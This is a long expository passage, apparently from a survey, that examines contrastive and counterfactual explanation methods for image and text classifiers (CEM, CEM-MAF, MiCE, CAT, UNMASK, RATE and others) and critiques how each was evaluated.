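Feghahati and colleagues judged most of their explanations themselves. Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts to evaluate CEM's explanations, first for company invoices and then for brain scans, and members of the same team later had 200 people rate explanations of face classifications. The experts and raters mostly approved, which shows that the explanations made sense to them, but the classifier may not work the way the explanations suggest.

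### Forty-five invoices

The invoices came from a large corporation and covered one year, tens of thousands of vendors and 150 countries. The team that approves invoices had labelled each as low, medium or high risk. The network's inputs were "events", yes-or-no facts that may indicate how risky an invoice is, such as a vendor having a PO box and no street address. A three-layer network trained on these events reached 91.6% accuracy in cross-validation.

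Three events applied to one medium-risk invoice: the company had registered the vendor, the goods were on a list of risky commodities, and the vendor's country had a poor score on a corruption index. CEM's pertinent positive (PP) consists of the first two, so the network still classifies the invoice as medium risk without the corruption score. The pertinent negative (PN) is an entry for the vendor on a US government list of forbidden parties, which would change the classification to high risk. The expert agreed with both parts of the explanation, since registration keeps the risk of a risky commodity manageable and the company would certainly block an invoice from a forbidden party.

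Experts judged 45 invoices in this way, 15 from each risk class. They also judged explanations from Lime and from layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), two methods that score the features present. LRP passes the predicted class's score back through the network, layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs that contributed to it. Neither method produces PPs, so Dhurandhar and colleagues used the positively scored features instead. They found no good substitute for PNs. The experts accepted 90.3% of CEM's PPs and 94.7% of its PNs, compared with 88.2% of LRP's explanations and 86.6% of Lime's.

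Each of the 45 invoices accounts for 2.2 percentage points, so CEM's lead over LRP is about one invoice, and its lead over Lime is fewer than two.

The high scores of all three methods are more informative. The company's data included these events because they bear on risk, so an expert who sees any two or three that apply to an invoice will probably find them reasonable. The study did not control for this, for example by also showing experts events picked at random from those that applied.

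Experts' acceptance of an explanation also doesn't show what the explanation omits. The medium-risk invoice's PP leaves out the country because the other two events were enough for the network to classify the invoice as medium risk. For a low-risk invoice in the same study, the PN is a vendor in a high-risk country. The experts endorsed both explanations, but only the second would give an auditor a reason to investigate whether the network penalises certain countries too heavily.

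### Plausible or faithful

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction, and the view that faithfulness comes in degrees, from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg.

The expert's remark about forbidden parties concerns plausibility, because it describes company policy and would be true even if the network ignored the list. The network's answer changed when CEM added the event, which is evidence that the network uses the list. PPs and PNs are faithful in this narrow sense whether or not an expert finds them plausible, but they may still omit the main reason for a decision, as with the pneumonia patient's sputum.

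A model can give a wrong answer and still explain faithfully how it got there, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out for language models that explain their own answers. An expert should find at least some of these explanations implausible. At 91.6% accuracy, the network would have misclassified about four of the 45 invoices if they were typical, but Dhurandhar and colleagues do not report what the experts thought of the explanations for those four. If the experts rejected them, CEM was helping to find errors, but if they accepted them, it was making errors look reasonable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns of the second outcome, in which a persuasive but unfaithful explanation hides a spurious correlation.

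One known check on an explanation method is to randomise the network's weights. If the explanations stay the same, they cannot depend on what the network learned. The invoice study could have used a version of this check by asking experts to rate explanations from the trained network and a randomised one, without knowing which was which. If the experts still accepted about 90% of the explanations from the randomised network, the score would mainly reflect the choice of inputs.

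### Ten brain scans

The brain scans came from ABIDE I, a public collection of scans from people with and without autism. Dhurandhar and colleagues used scans from 147 autistic and 146 typical participants and measured the correlations in activity among 200 brain regions. A single-layer network used these correlations to classify participants as autistic or typical. It was about 61% accurate on people left out of training, compared with about 50% for guessing.

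Dhurandhar and colleagues examined the explanations for ten people, five of whom the network had classified as autistic. In four of these five, the PPs mostly involved the visual network, and in all five the PNs mostly involved the default mode network, a group of regions that is active at rest. The pattern was reversed for the five people classified as typical. LRP highlighted the visual network in only two of the five people classified as autistic. The researchers considered CEM better than LRP because its results agreed with earlier reports that autistic people have an over-connected visual network and an under-connected default mode network. They also wrote that such explanations can help reduce false positives and false negatives in diagnosis, but they did not test this by having clinicians make diagnoses with and without the explanations.

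The agreement with neuroscience is weak evidence, partly because the network is only 61% accurate, misclassifying about 114 of the 293 participants. The paper does not give the diagnoses of the ten, but if the network did equally badly on them, about two of the five brains it classified as autistic belonged to people without autism. The default-mode pattern nevertheless appeared in all five, so it would make a wrong diagnosis look as well founded as a right one.

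The ten explanations are also not ten independent confirmations. In a single-layer network, the score is normally a weighted sum,

$$s=b+\sum_k w_k x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the strength of connection $k$ and the answer is "autistic" if $s$ is above 0. The PPs of an "autistic" classification then come from connections with positive weights. So do the PNs of a "typical" one, because strengthening those connections pushes the answer towards "autistic". Negative weights supply the other two groups. If the positive weights lie mostly in the visual network and the negative ones in the default mode network, the whole pattern follows, including the reversal.

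An explanation of an autism classifier can also easily agree with the literature. In *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025) cite reports of abnormalities in the frontal and temporal cortex, amygdala, cerebellum, visual cortex and default mode network, and few explanations would miss all of these. Their classifier, also trained on ABIDE I, relied most on visual regions. Because genetic studies link the same regions to autism, the researchers concluded that the classifier had found genuine markers of autism rather than artefacts of the dataset.

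They report 98.2% accuracy, which may be inflated. Before training, they used the diagnoses to select 1,000 of 6,670 connections, and they do not state whether they repeated the selection without the test participants in each round. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, including the test data in the selection raised the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48.

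Vidya and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the literature. They deleted the connections that an explanation method ranked highest, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost. Lime, one of the seven methods they compared, did little better than a random ranking.

Stricter tests still give results not far above chance. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, tested classifiers on ABIDE scans from sites not used in training. They measured how often a classifier ranks an autistic person above a typical one, where chance is 0.5. A graph neural network scored 0.648, and a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, scored 0.679. Madani, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Anatomy*, found that one of their ABIDE classifiers relied on default-mode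 regions. These regions are plausible, but the paper does not treat them as proof that scanner site, head motion, age or sex played no role. It calls for tests that alter the highlighted features and check whether the classifier's output changes.

### Adding attributes instead of ink

CEM cannot explain classifiers of colour photographs because such photographs have no pixel value that means "nothing is there". Raising the pixel values of a dark mole on pale skin, for example, makes the mole disappear, but CEM would count this as an addition. *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces CEM-MAF (for "monotonic attribute functions"), which redefines "adding" as raising named attributes, such as makeup or high cheekbones, without lowering any others.

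Each attribute has a function $g_i$ that gives a higher value the more strongly the attribute is present. For faces, these functions are separate classifiers trained on labelled photographs. Where no labels exist, they are dimensions of a generator's latent space that the researchers have inspected and named. To find a PN, the method searches for a point $z$ in latent space whose generated image $x=G(z)$ minimises

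$$\begin{aligned}&\gamma\sum_i\max\{g_i(x_0)-g_i(x),\,0\}+\beta\|g(x)\|_1\\&-c\cdot\min\{\max_{j\neq t_0}[\text{Pred}(x)]_j-[\text{Pred}(x)]_{t_0},\;\kappa\}\\&+\eta\|x_0-x\|_2^2+\nu\|z_0-z\|_2^2\end{aligned}$$

The first term penalises every attribute that falls below its original value. The second keeps the attributes' total low, so few rise. The third rewards another class's lead over the original class, up to the margin $\kappa$, as in CEM. The last two keep the new image close to the original in pixels and in latent space.

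PPs still consist of parts of the original image, but the parts are now patches of neighbouring, similar pixels, known as superpixels.

### Moles, faces and trousers

Luss and colleagues first applied CEM-MAF to a classifier of seven kinds of skin lesion. They picked ten latent dimensions that correspond to size, roundness, darkness and border sharpness. In one example, the classifier relabels a melanoma as an ordinary mole when the lesion is made rounder, and in another, it relabels a harmless keratosis as a melanoma when the lesion is made darker. They consider the first change intuitive because melanomas tend to be asymmetrical. Their descriptions of the lesions come from Healthline, a consumer health website, and they report no judgements by dermatologists.

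The add-only rule is much less restrictive here than it was for ink. In the six published examples, "darker" and "lighter" both count as additions, as do "rounder" and "more oval".

The face classifier used CelebA and had eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not. Raising the cheekbones of an unsmiling young man changed the prediction to smiling, and adding makeup to a man changed it to female.

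Luss and colleagues compared their PPs with the regions that Lime and Grad-CAM selected. The table gives the average number of patches or pixels each method selected and how often the classifier still predicted the original class from those alone.

| Images | CEM-MAF | Lime | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (200 patches) | 25.8; 100% | 79.3; 98.9% | 174; 97.4% |
| Faces (200 patches) | 11.1; 100% | 66.0; 56.8% | 32.0; 32.6% |
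| Clothes (784 pixels) | 52.1; 100% | 236; 95.1% | 330; 58.0% |
| Shoes (784 pixels) | 38.9; 100% | 240; 100% | 210; 78.8% |

As with CEM, the 100% follows from the definition of a PP. Lime and Grad-CAM don't search for parts that are sufficient alone, so the comparison favours CEM-MAF. A fairer test is to add the patches or pixels one at a time, starting with the most important, and check whether the classifier's confidence rises with each step. A perfect method scores −1. CEM-MAF scored −0.73 on the lesions, against −0.61 for Lime and −0.42 for Grad-CAM, and it also came first on faces. Lime did better on shoes, scoring −0.58 against CEM-MAF's −0.41.

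The clothes and shoes come from Fashion-MNIST and are greyscale, so the original CEM could also be applied to them. For a pair of trousers, it found no PN with a reasonably small number of added pixels. CEM-MAF added sleeves and filled in the fabric between the legs, and the classifier labelled the result a coat. This large change is a fairly short step in the latent space of a generator that can produce sleeves, but CEM has to build it from individual pixels. Luss and colleagues do not report how often each method failed, so the example shows a difference between the methods but not its size.

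When CEM and CEM-MAF both succeed, the more sensible picture is not necessarily more faithful to the classifier. For a sneaker, CEM-MAF added a heel and some fabric to make an ankle boot. CEM changed a few pixels to get "sandal", and Luss and colleagues write that it is not clear why. If such a small change can make the classifier predict "sandal", CEM's explanation reveals a weakness that CEM-MAF's does not.

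### An oval face and a missing fringe

Two of the face explanations would be worth following up in an audit. In one, the classifier's label changes from young smiling woman to old smiling woman when the face becomes more oval. Face shape is an odd sign of age, so the classifier may have learned a pattern in the CelebA dataset.

However, the oval-face attribute is unreliable. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labelled the same 1,000 CelebA images and disagreed about oval faces in 466, close to what guessing would produce. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the CEM-MAF paper, reports that its oval-face function was right on 63.7% of test images. "Oval face" may therefore stand for something else that changed in the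 picture. An auditor would have to look at many such pairs, find what they have in common and then edit that feature alone.

In the other explanation, the predicted sex changes from woman to man when the hair is a single colour and the fringe is gone. The classifier may associate a fringe with women. This lead is more reliable because the function for fringes was right 93.0% of the time. A simple test would be to remove or add only the fringe on many faces and count how often the predicted sex changes.

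But this change removes a fringe instead of adding an attribute. Luss and colleagues explain that their method penalises removals but doesn't forbid them. The weights they report for faces, with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both 100, offset that penalty. If an attribute falls from $a$ to $b$, the first term adds $100(a-b)$ for the loss, and the second adds $100b$ for what remains. The sum is $100a$, the same as if the attribute hadn't changed. Removals therefore don't increase the sum of these two terms, while additions increase it by 100 per unit. If the team used these weights for this face, the objective favoured removing listed attributes over adding them.

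The change in hair colour may be a second removal, because the woman had black hair with brown highlights and the change left only one colour.

### What the list leaves out

CEM-MAF's explanations can include only the attributes on its list. For the faces, Luss and colleagues chose 11 of CelebA's 40 attributes, based on earlier studies and on what might be relevant to the classes. This is reasonable for explaining expected behaviour, but the list will leave out attributes behind biases that nobody expected.

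If the classifier recognises men partly by their neckties, which are not among the 11 listed attributes, the search may well add a tie to an image of a woman, because the attribute penalties don't apply to features outside the list. Only the last two terms, which keep the image close to the original, discourage this change. The written explanation would then include whichever listed attributes changed along with the tie, perhaps "less makeup", and anyone who read only the text would suspect the wrong feature. Someone who compared the pictures might notice the tie, but a faint watermark would be harder to spot.

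The choice of list also affects the explanations that look right. Luss and colleagues left "smiling" off the list because saying that a smiling person is smiling would be useless. The search then explained smiles by high cheekbones, which may describe nearly the same change in the face.

PPs do not depend on names in this way, and one of them led the team to a bias. The earlier version of the paper states that the PPs for ordinary moles contained a single patch "due to heavy dataset bias for this class". Presumably, moles were so common in the training data that the classifier predicted "mole" from almost no evidence. The team did not test this, though they could have started by giving the classifier a blank image. The later version of the paper omits the remark about bias.

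### Two hundred ratings

Luss and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to recruit 200 people who worked in information technology. Each participant saw 24 CelebA faces with the classifier's answer and an explanation, and rated how much the explanation helped them understand which features the classifier had used. They then saw a second explanation from another method and rated how much it added. Half the participants compared CEM-MAF as a whole with Lime and Grad-CAM, and the other half rated its PPs and PNs separately.

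CEM-MAF had a slight advantage in both ratings. Against Grad-CAM, the p-values were 0.0018 for the first explanation and 0.0006 for the second. The advantage came mainly from the PNs, since the PPs did about as well as Grad-CAM. But the PNs came with a written list of changes, whereas the other methods only showed highlighted regions. The participants may have preferred written explanations to highlighted regions, regardless of what was written.

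None of the questions had a right answer, so the study measured how useful people found the explanations, not whether they could find errors with them. Luss and colleagues argue that testing people's own decisions would show little, because people can recognise a smile without help, and that asking them to guess the classifier's answer would favour methods that reveal more of the image. These are good reasons not to use those two tasks, but they could have trained one classifier with a known fault and one without, and asked participants which was which.

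Ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed similar meals. People trusted and preferred the lists, but were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw similar meals.

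The same conflict may appear in the CEM-MAF study. Luss and colleagues suggest that a pertinent positive of only two patches can show that a classifier needs too little evidence and should not be trusted, but their participants found explanations with few patches less useful.

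## Text classifiers tested with minimal edits

CEM can blank out a pixel in a digit image because black means no ink, but text has no equivalent value. Deleting "women" from "I hate women" leaves a fragment, so if the classifier's output changes, the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) describes problems with the usual substitutes. One is to replace the word with a mask, which many language models are trained to fill in. But a classifier built from such a model is then trained on complete sentences, so masked sentences differ from the text it was trained to classify. Another is to fill the gap with a language model's prediction, but BERT, a widely used model, restores the original word about half the time.

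An add-only rule is also hard to apply to text, because words have no scale like a pixel's brightness. Adding a word can also remove meaning, as when "not" is added to "the film was good" and the praise is lost. Most of the methods below therefore drop the rule and look for counterfactuals that insert, delete or replace words.

### How MiCE finds a small edit

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) use two models. The predictor is the classifier under study. The editor, based on the language model T5, rewrites parts of the input until the predictor predicts a chosen contrast class.

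MiCE first trains its editor to produce wording that fits a given class. For each training text, it uses the predictor's gradients to estimate how strongly each word affects the score for the text's label. It then hides the most influential words, between 20% and 55% of the text, puts the label in front and trains the editor to restore what is missing. An editor trained on film reviews learns to fill the gaps with praise after "positive" and complaints after "negative".

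To explain a decision, MiCE again hides influential words but puts the contrast label in front of the text, so the editor writes text to suit that label. Hiding too few words may leave the prediction unchanged, while hiding too many makes the edit larger than necessary. MiCE therefore runs a four-step binary search over the share of hidden words, from 0 to 55%, and the editor writes 15 versions at each step. If no version flips the prediction, the three most promising go into another round, for up to three rounds in total. A round that starts from three versions needs 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 rewritten texts.

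Ross and colleagues measure the size of an edit $e(x)$ to a text $x$ of $N$ words, and how natural the result is, as

$$\text{minimality}=\frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(x,e(x))}{N},\qquad \text{fluency}=\frac{\text{loss}(e(x))}{\text{loss}(x)}$$

Here $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The loss measures how badly a language model predicts each word from all the others. A fluency near 1 means the edited text is about as predictable as the original.

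They tested MiCE on IMDB film reviews, newsgroup posts sorted by topic, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. It flipped 100%, 99.2% and 91.5% of the predictions respectively, with average edits of 17.3%, 26.1% and 33.1% of the text's length. Fluency was between 0.97 and 0.98. Like CEM's perfect scores, the high flip rates are weak evidence of the edits' quality. When the team left the labels out of both stages, MiCE still flipped 99.4% of the film reviews, but the edits were more than twice as large.

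The edits are also not strictly minimal. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough to change the prediction, so an edit that replaces six words does not show which of the six mattered.

### Two trips and a score out of ten

In one RACE passage, George takes his friend Mark up in a small plane and does tricks. After they land, Mark thanks him for "those two trips" and explains that he means his first and his last. The question is how often Mark went up. The correct answer is "only once", but the predictor chose "twice". With "only once" as the contrast class, the edit changed both mentions of "two trips" to "tricks".

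Ross and colleagues conclude that Mark's joke contributed to the predictor's error, and suggest that a developer might investigate whether the predictor handles non-literal language poorly. The predictor may instead have matched "two trips" to "twice". This explanation fits at least as well, because the edit removed "two trips" but kept the punchline about the first and last time. Testing passages where a plain statement, rather than a joke, corrects a misleading number would help separate the two explanations, but the team did not take the case further.

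The other use combines many edits. One enthusiastic film review of about 105 words ends with "7/10". Changing that to "4/10" was enough for the predictor to call the review negative. To see whether scores mattered more generally, the team took the 902 edits, out of 5,000, with a minimality of at most 0.05. For each word $t$ they divided its share of all removals, $p_r(t)$, and its share of all insertions, $p_i(t)$, by its share of all words in the reviews, $p(t)$. These words had the highest ratios:

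| Change of prediction | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Ross and colleagues infer that the predictor may ignore the content of a review that includes a score. The "7/10" review is a clear example. The table shows that scores are unusually effective, but it does not give the number of edits that involve one, and restricting the analysis to tiny edits favours words that have a large effect on their own. Whether relying on scores is a fault depends on how the classifier is used. A score is good evidence of the reviewer's opinion, but a classifier that relies on scores may do badly on reviews without them.

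The team also planted a fault by putting "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer in 10% of the RACE training data. The resulting predictor was 84% accurate on the test set, the same as the normal one. MiCE inserted the planted phrase in 17.2% of its edits.

This test has the same weakness as CDeepEx's grey square. If the editor was also trained on the altered data, as the usual procedure implies, it may have learned to write the phrase next to the target answer regardless of the predictor. Running the same editor against the normal predictor would show how much of the 17.2% comes from the editor, but Ross and colleagues don't report this comparison.

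### Different words, same flip

Other researchers had asked people to edit IMDB reviews so that the true sentiment changed. In 76 cases, the human edit also flipped the output of Ross and colleagues' predictor. MiCE flipped all 76 too, with edits of similar size (0.179, against 0.149 for people). But on average it changed only 29.8% of the original words that people had changed. Picking the same number of words at random would give an overlap of at most about 18%, so MiCE and people agreed more than they would by chance, though not by much.

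Both edits flip the same predictor on the same review, so both are valid counterfactuals and neither is the only explanation. This is unsurprising, since reviews tend to state their verdict several times. The people and MiCE also had different aims, because MiCE only has to change the predictor's answer. An edit that flips the prediction while a reader would still call the review positive, as with "4/10", points to a shortcut. It would have been useful to know how many of the 76 MiCE edits were like this.

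### Naming the topics that changed

With several edits available, a method needs some way to choose. Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, choose by topic. Their method, CAT, brings the named attributes of CEM-MAF to text and shares two authors with it. It uses classifiers for 42 topics, such as medicine or hockey, trained on news headlines and newsgroup posts. If $\zeta_i(x)$ is the score for topic $i$, $f$ the classifier under study and $y$ its original answer, CAT looks for the edited text $x'$ that maximises

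$$\begin{aligned}&\max_i|\zeta_i(x')-\zeta_i(x)|-\beta\,\#\{i:|\zeta_i(x')-\zeta_i(x)|>\tau\}\\&+\lambda\max_{j\neq y}\{[f(x')]_j-[f(x)]_y\}+\eta\,p_{\text{LM}}(x')-\nu\,d_{\text{Lev}}(x',x)\end{aligned}$$

The first term rewards a large change in at least one topic, and the second penalises each topic that changes by more than $\tau$. The other terms favour a new class, fluent text and few edited words. CAT replaces or inserts words at the most influential places, using BERT's suggestions, and keeps the best candidates for the next round.

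In one example, changing "File" to "Salary" in the headline "Kazaa Owner Cheers File-Swapping Decision" moves it from technology to sport. CAT lists baseball, hockey and items for sale as added topics and computing topics as removed. Chemmengath and colleagues say that such lists reveal which topics the classifier finds relevant, but the topic scores come from 42 other classifiers, not the one being explained. In another example, from a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, a chrome sink becomes rust-coloured and CAT lists "space" as an added topic. Chemmengath and colleagues explain that rust is an important issue in space exploration, but it seems more likely that a topic classifier trained on newsgroup posts gives odd scores to sentences about sinks.

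Chemmengath and colleagues propose using CAT to find gender bias, for example in a classifier that routes customers' messages to departments. One edit might remove a pronoun and another might replace a gendered noun, so the pattern is hard to see from the words alone. If both edits changed the score for an attribute such as motherhood, CAT's attribute list would show what they have in common. The idea is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it, and, as with CEM-MAF, it works only if the attribute is on the list. The researchers warn that a developer could hide a bias by leaving sensitive attributes off.

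In two studies, a total of 75 participants tried to work out the original class of a headline from its explanation. They did better with CAT than with MiCE or an older method, GYC. They also did significantly better with CAT without its topic list than with GYC. The task doesn't involve finding a fault, and the topic list can reveal the answer, since "cryptography removed" suggests that the headline was about technology.

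### Enough for the label, or needed for it

Balkır and colleagues avoid choosing a single edit by averaging over about a hundred. They give each word two scores. Necessity is the probability that replacing the word changes the prediction, and sufficiency is the probability that putting the word into similar texts produces the prediction. For word $i$ with value $a$, prediction $y$, and texts $c$ similar to the input,

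$$N=P\big(f(c_{i\leftarrow a'})=y'\mid c_i=a,\;f(c)=y\big)$$

$$S=P\big(f(c_{i\leftarrow a})=y\mid c_i=a',\;f(c)=y'\big)$$

where $a'$ is another value and $y'$ another class. In practice, they estimate necessity by replacing the word, often along with others, and sufficiency by keeping it and replacing others. Sufficiency is thus a graded version of a pertinent positive, with ordinary words instead of blanks in the rest of the text.

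Hate speech shows why necessity and sufficiency need to be considered separately. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for a hate speech label, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, because most sentences about women are harmless. A slur might reasonably be sufficient. Balkır and colleagues tested only the identity terms "women" and "Muslims". They used six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets (Founta, Davidson and Vidgen), with one classifier per dataset for a "hate" label and one for a broader "abuse" label.

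The team computed the scores on openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test cases, and then checked how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups.

| Classifier | "Women": sufficiency | Wrongly flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
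| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Across these twelve pairs, the correlation between sufficiency and the error rate is 0.95. It is 0.62 for the single importance scores from Lime and 0.76 for those from SHAP. Twelve pairs are few, but this is stronger evidence than approving comments from viewers, because the explanations of hateful sentences predicted errors on different, harmless ones.

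Low necessity suggests the opposite fault, that the classifier responds to angry wording whatever its target. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest average necessity for the two terms and flagged 37% of sentences that abuse objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest and flagged none of them. Balkır and colleagues also count abuse of individuals as an error, which is fair for the hate classifiers but odd for those trained to detect abuse.

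### Testing a suspected shortcut

MiCE and CAT accept any edit that flips the prediction. Testing whether a classifier relies on a particular feature requires removing that feature without changing the correct label, then checking whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automates both the choice of which feature to suspect and the test itself.

The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. A program removes duplicates, runs the patterns on all the examples and keeps those associated with a label, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The association must hold on one part of the data and again on the rest. In MNLI, a standard dataset for natural-language inference, each example has a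 premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For this dataset, these steps reduced 625 proposals to 10.

A correlation in the data does not show that the classifier uses it. UNMASK first looks at texts that have the pattern but not its usual label, and checks whether the classifier still predicts that label too often. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. If the labels disagree, GPT-4o has to try again. For each accepted edit $x'$, UNMASK computes

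$$\Delta p=p(y_k\mid x')-p(y_k\mid x)$$

where $y_k$ is the label associated with the pattern. It counts the pattern as exploited if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

BERT exploited nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, exploited six. Removing an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of "follows" by 15.0 points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points. Earlier research had already identified both shortcuts, so Ravuru and Srivastava could check their method against known answers. However, GPT-4o's training data probably included that research, which makes the rediscovery less impressive.

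There was one pattern for which neither model passed the test. It pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, and its odds ratio of 10.0 is the highest of the ten. The results don't support Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that this pattern proves a strong correlation need not affect the model. The average fall was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation, but the test had 27 edited texts, compared with 421 for negation. In BERT, the standardised effect was slightly larger than for negation (0.32 against 0.28). A better example is a pattern that combines "there", "is" or "are" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. BERT used it, but for RoBERTa the effect was close to zero across 78 texts.

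The effects were much larger on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not. Both models exploited all ten patterns. Six of these contained identity terms, covering all the groups that the dataset's creators had labelled by hand except "male" and "female". Removing religious terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43.0 points. The largest fall, 66.8 points, came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid", though these are not a spurious feature of toxic comments.

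Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point about sentiment. On IMDB and another set of film reviews, UNMASK selected words such as "terrible" and "superb", and the classifier exploited none of the 13 patterns that UNMASK could test. They expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. The result does not contradict MiCE's finding about scores, since none of the ten IMDB patterns UNMASK selected concerned a score.

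They also used the CivilComments patterns to retrain BERT. Its accuracy on its worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work that used hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%. Patterns from simple word statistics, put through the same filter, reached 68.2%, which means much of the gain did not require GPT-4o's proposals.

Some shortcuts can't be expressed in a line of code. In *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023) built a dashboard for comparing similar examples that have different labels. They found that one model took "a wrestler is jumping off of the ring to hit his competitor" to imply that two men were competing, although the premise doesn't specify the competitor's sex. A person can recognise this as a stereotype about wrestling, but a test for particular words would catch only this instance.

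### When an edit changes too much

The main objection to all these methods is that a language model may change more than the feature under test. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a 2025 paper on models that score answers, calls ideal counterfactuals for text intractable and uses approximations instead.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* that an approximately minimal edit can mislead. They added typos only to IMDB reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. The first letter should not affect the score from a reward model, which is trained to rate responses. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore suggests that the reward model penalises initial vowels.

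Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. For a text $x$ that has the feature, they compare

$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x,0),1)\big)-R\big(\text{Re}(x,0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the score and $\text{Re}(x,w)$ rewrites $x$ to have the feature ($w=1$) or lack it ($w=0$). Both texts have now been through GPT-4o, so neither has typos. In the example both score −5.6, and the difference is zero. Across the whole set, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos the team added, while the error from a single rewrite grew. They prove that the method is unbiased if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their influence on the score simply adds to that of the feature.

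Reber and colleagues also tested whether a sentiment classifier scored longer reviews as more positive. The single rewrite caused much less error here. Both estimates were close to zero, though the single-rewrite estimate shifted as the team strengthened the correlation between length and sentiment in the data.

The objection affects the methods in this section differently. A MiCE edit shows every changed word, and the predictor does give the new answer for the edited text, so unintended changes can mislead readers only about which change mattered. MiCE's fluency score does not help identify which one mattered, since correcting typos would improve the score. CAT's topic list would show an unintended change only if it affected one of the 42 topics.

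Balkır and colleagues trained their language model only on comments labelled neutral, because a model trained on all online comments might generate hateful text around the word "Muslims". The classifier would be correct to react to that text, but the test would attribute the reaction to the word. The researchers also repeated the experiment with masks instead of generated words. The necessity scores were mostly lower, but the overall pattern was the same.

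For UNMASK, one human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern. Neither figure measures whether the rest of the text stayed the same. In a published example about temples in Nepal, one edit removed four of the ten MNLI patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge the problem and treat $\Delta p$ as an upper bound on the effect of each pattern. This bound holds only if the other changes do not push the prediction the opposite way. On CivilComments they also ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, and nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT. That test rules out the other listed patterns as the cause, but not a general effect of GPT-4o's rewording. To measure that effect, they could have had GPT-4o reword the same comments while keeping the pattern.

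## One misclassified image explained by concepts

Conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE) change a network's activations, the numbers it computes between the pixels and the label, whereas MiCE and UNMASK edit the input itself. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) presents the method, which is designed for images that a classifier got wrong. The correct label is the contrast class, and the explanation lists concepts, such as snow or stripes, that are too weak or too strong in the activations for that label.

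### Learning a concept vector

To learn a vector for "snow", one runs about 100 images with snow and 100 without through the network and records the activations at one layer. Abid and colleagues used the last layer before the class scores of ResNet18, a common image network. At this layer, each image becomes a list of 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space. A support vector machine then finds the flat boundary that best separates the snow images from the others. The concept vector $c_i$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the snow side. This step comes from TCAV, a 2018 method that measures how sensitive a whole class is to a concept.

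If $b(x)$ stands for the activations of an image $x$, and $\phi_i$ for the offset of the boundary, then

$$m_i=c_i\cdot b(x)+\phi_i$$

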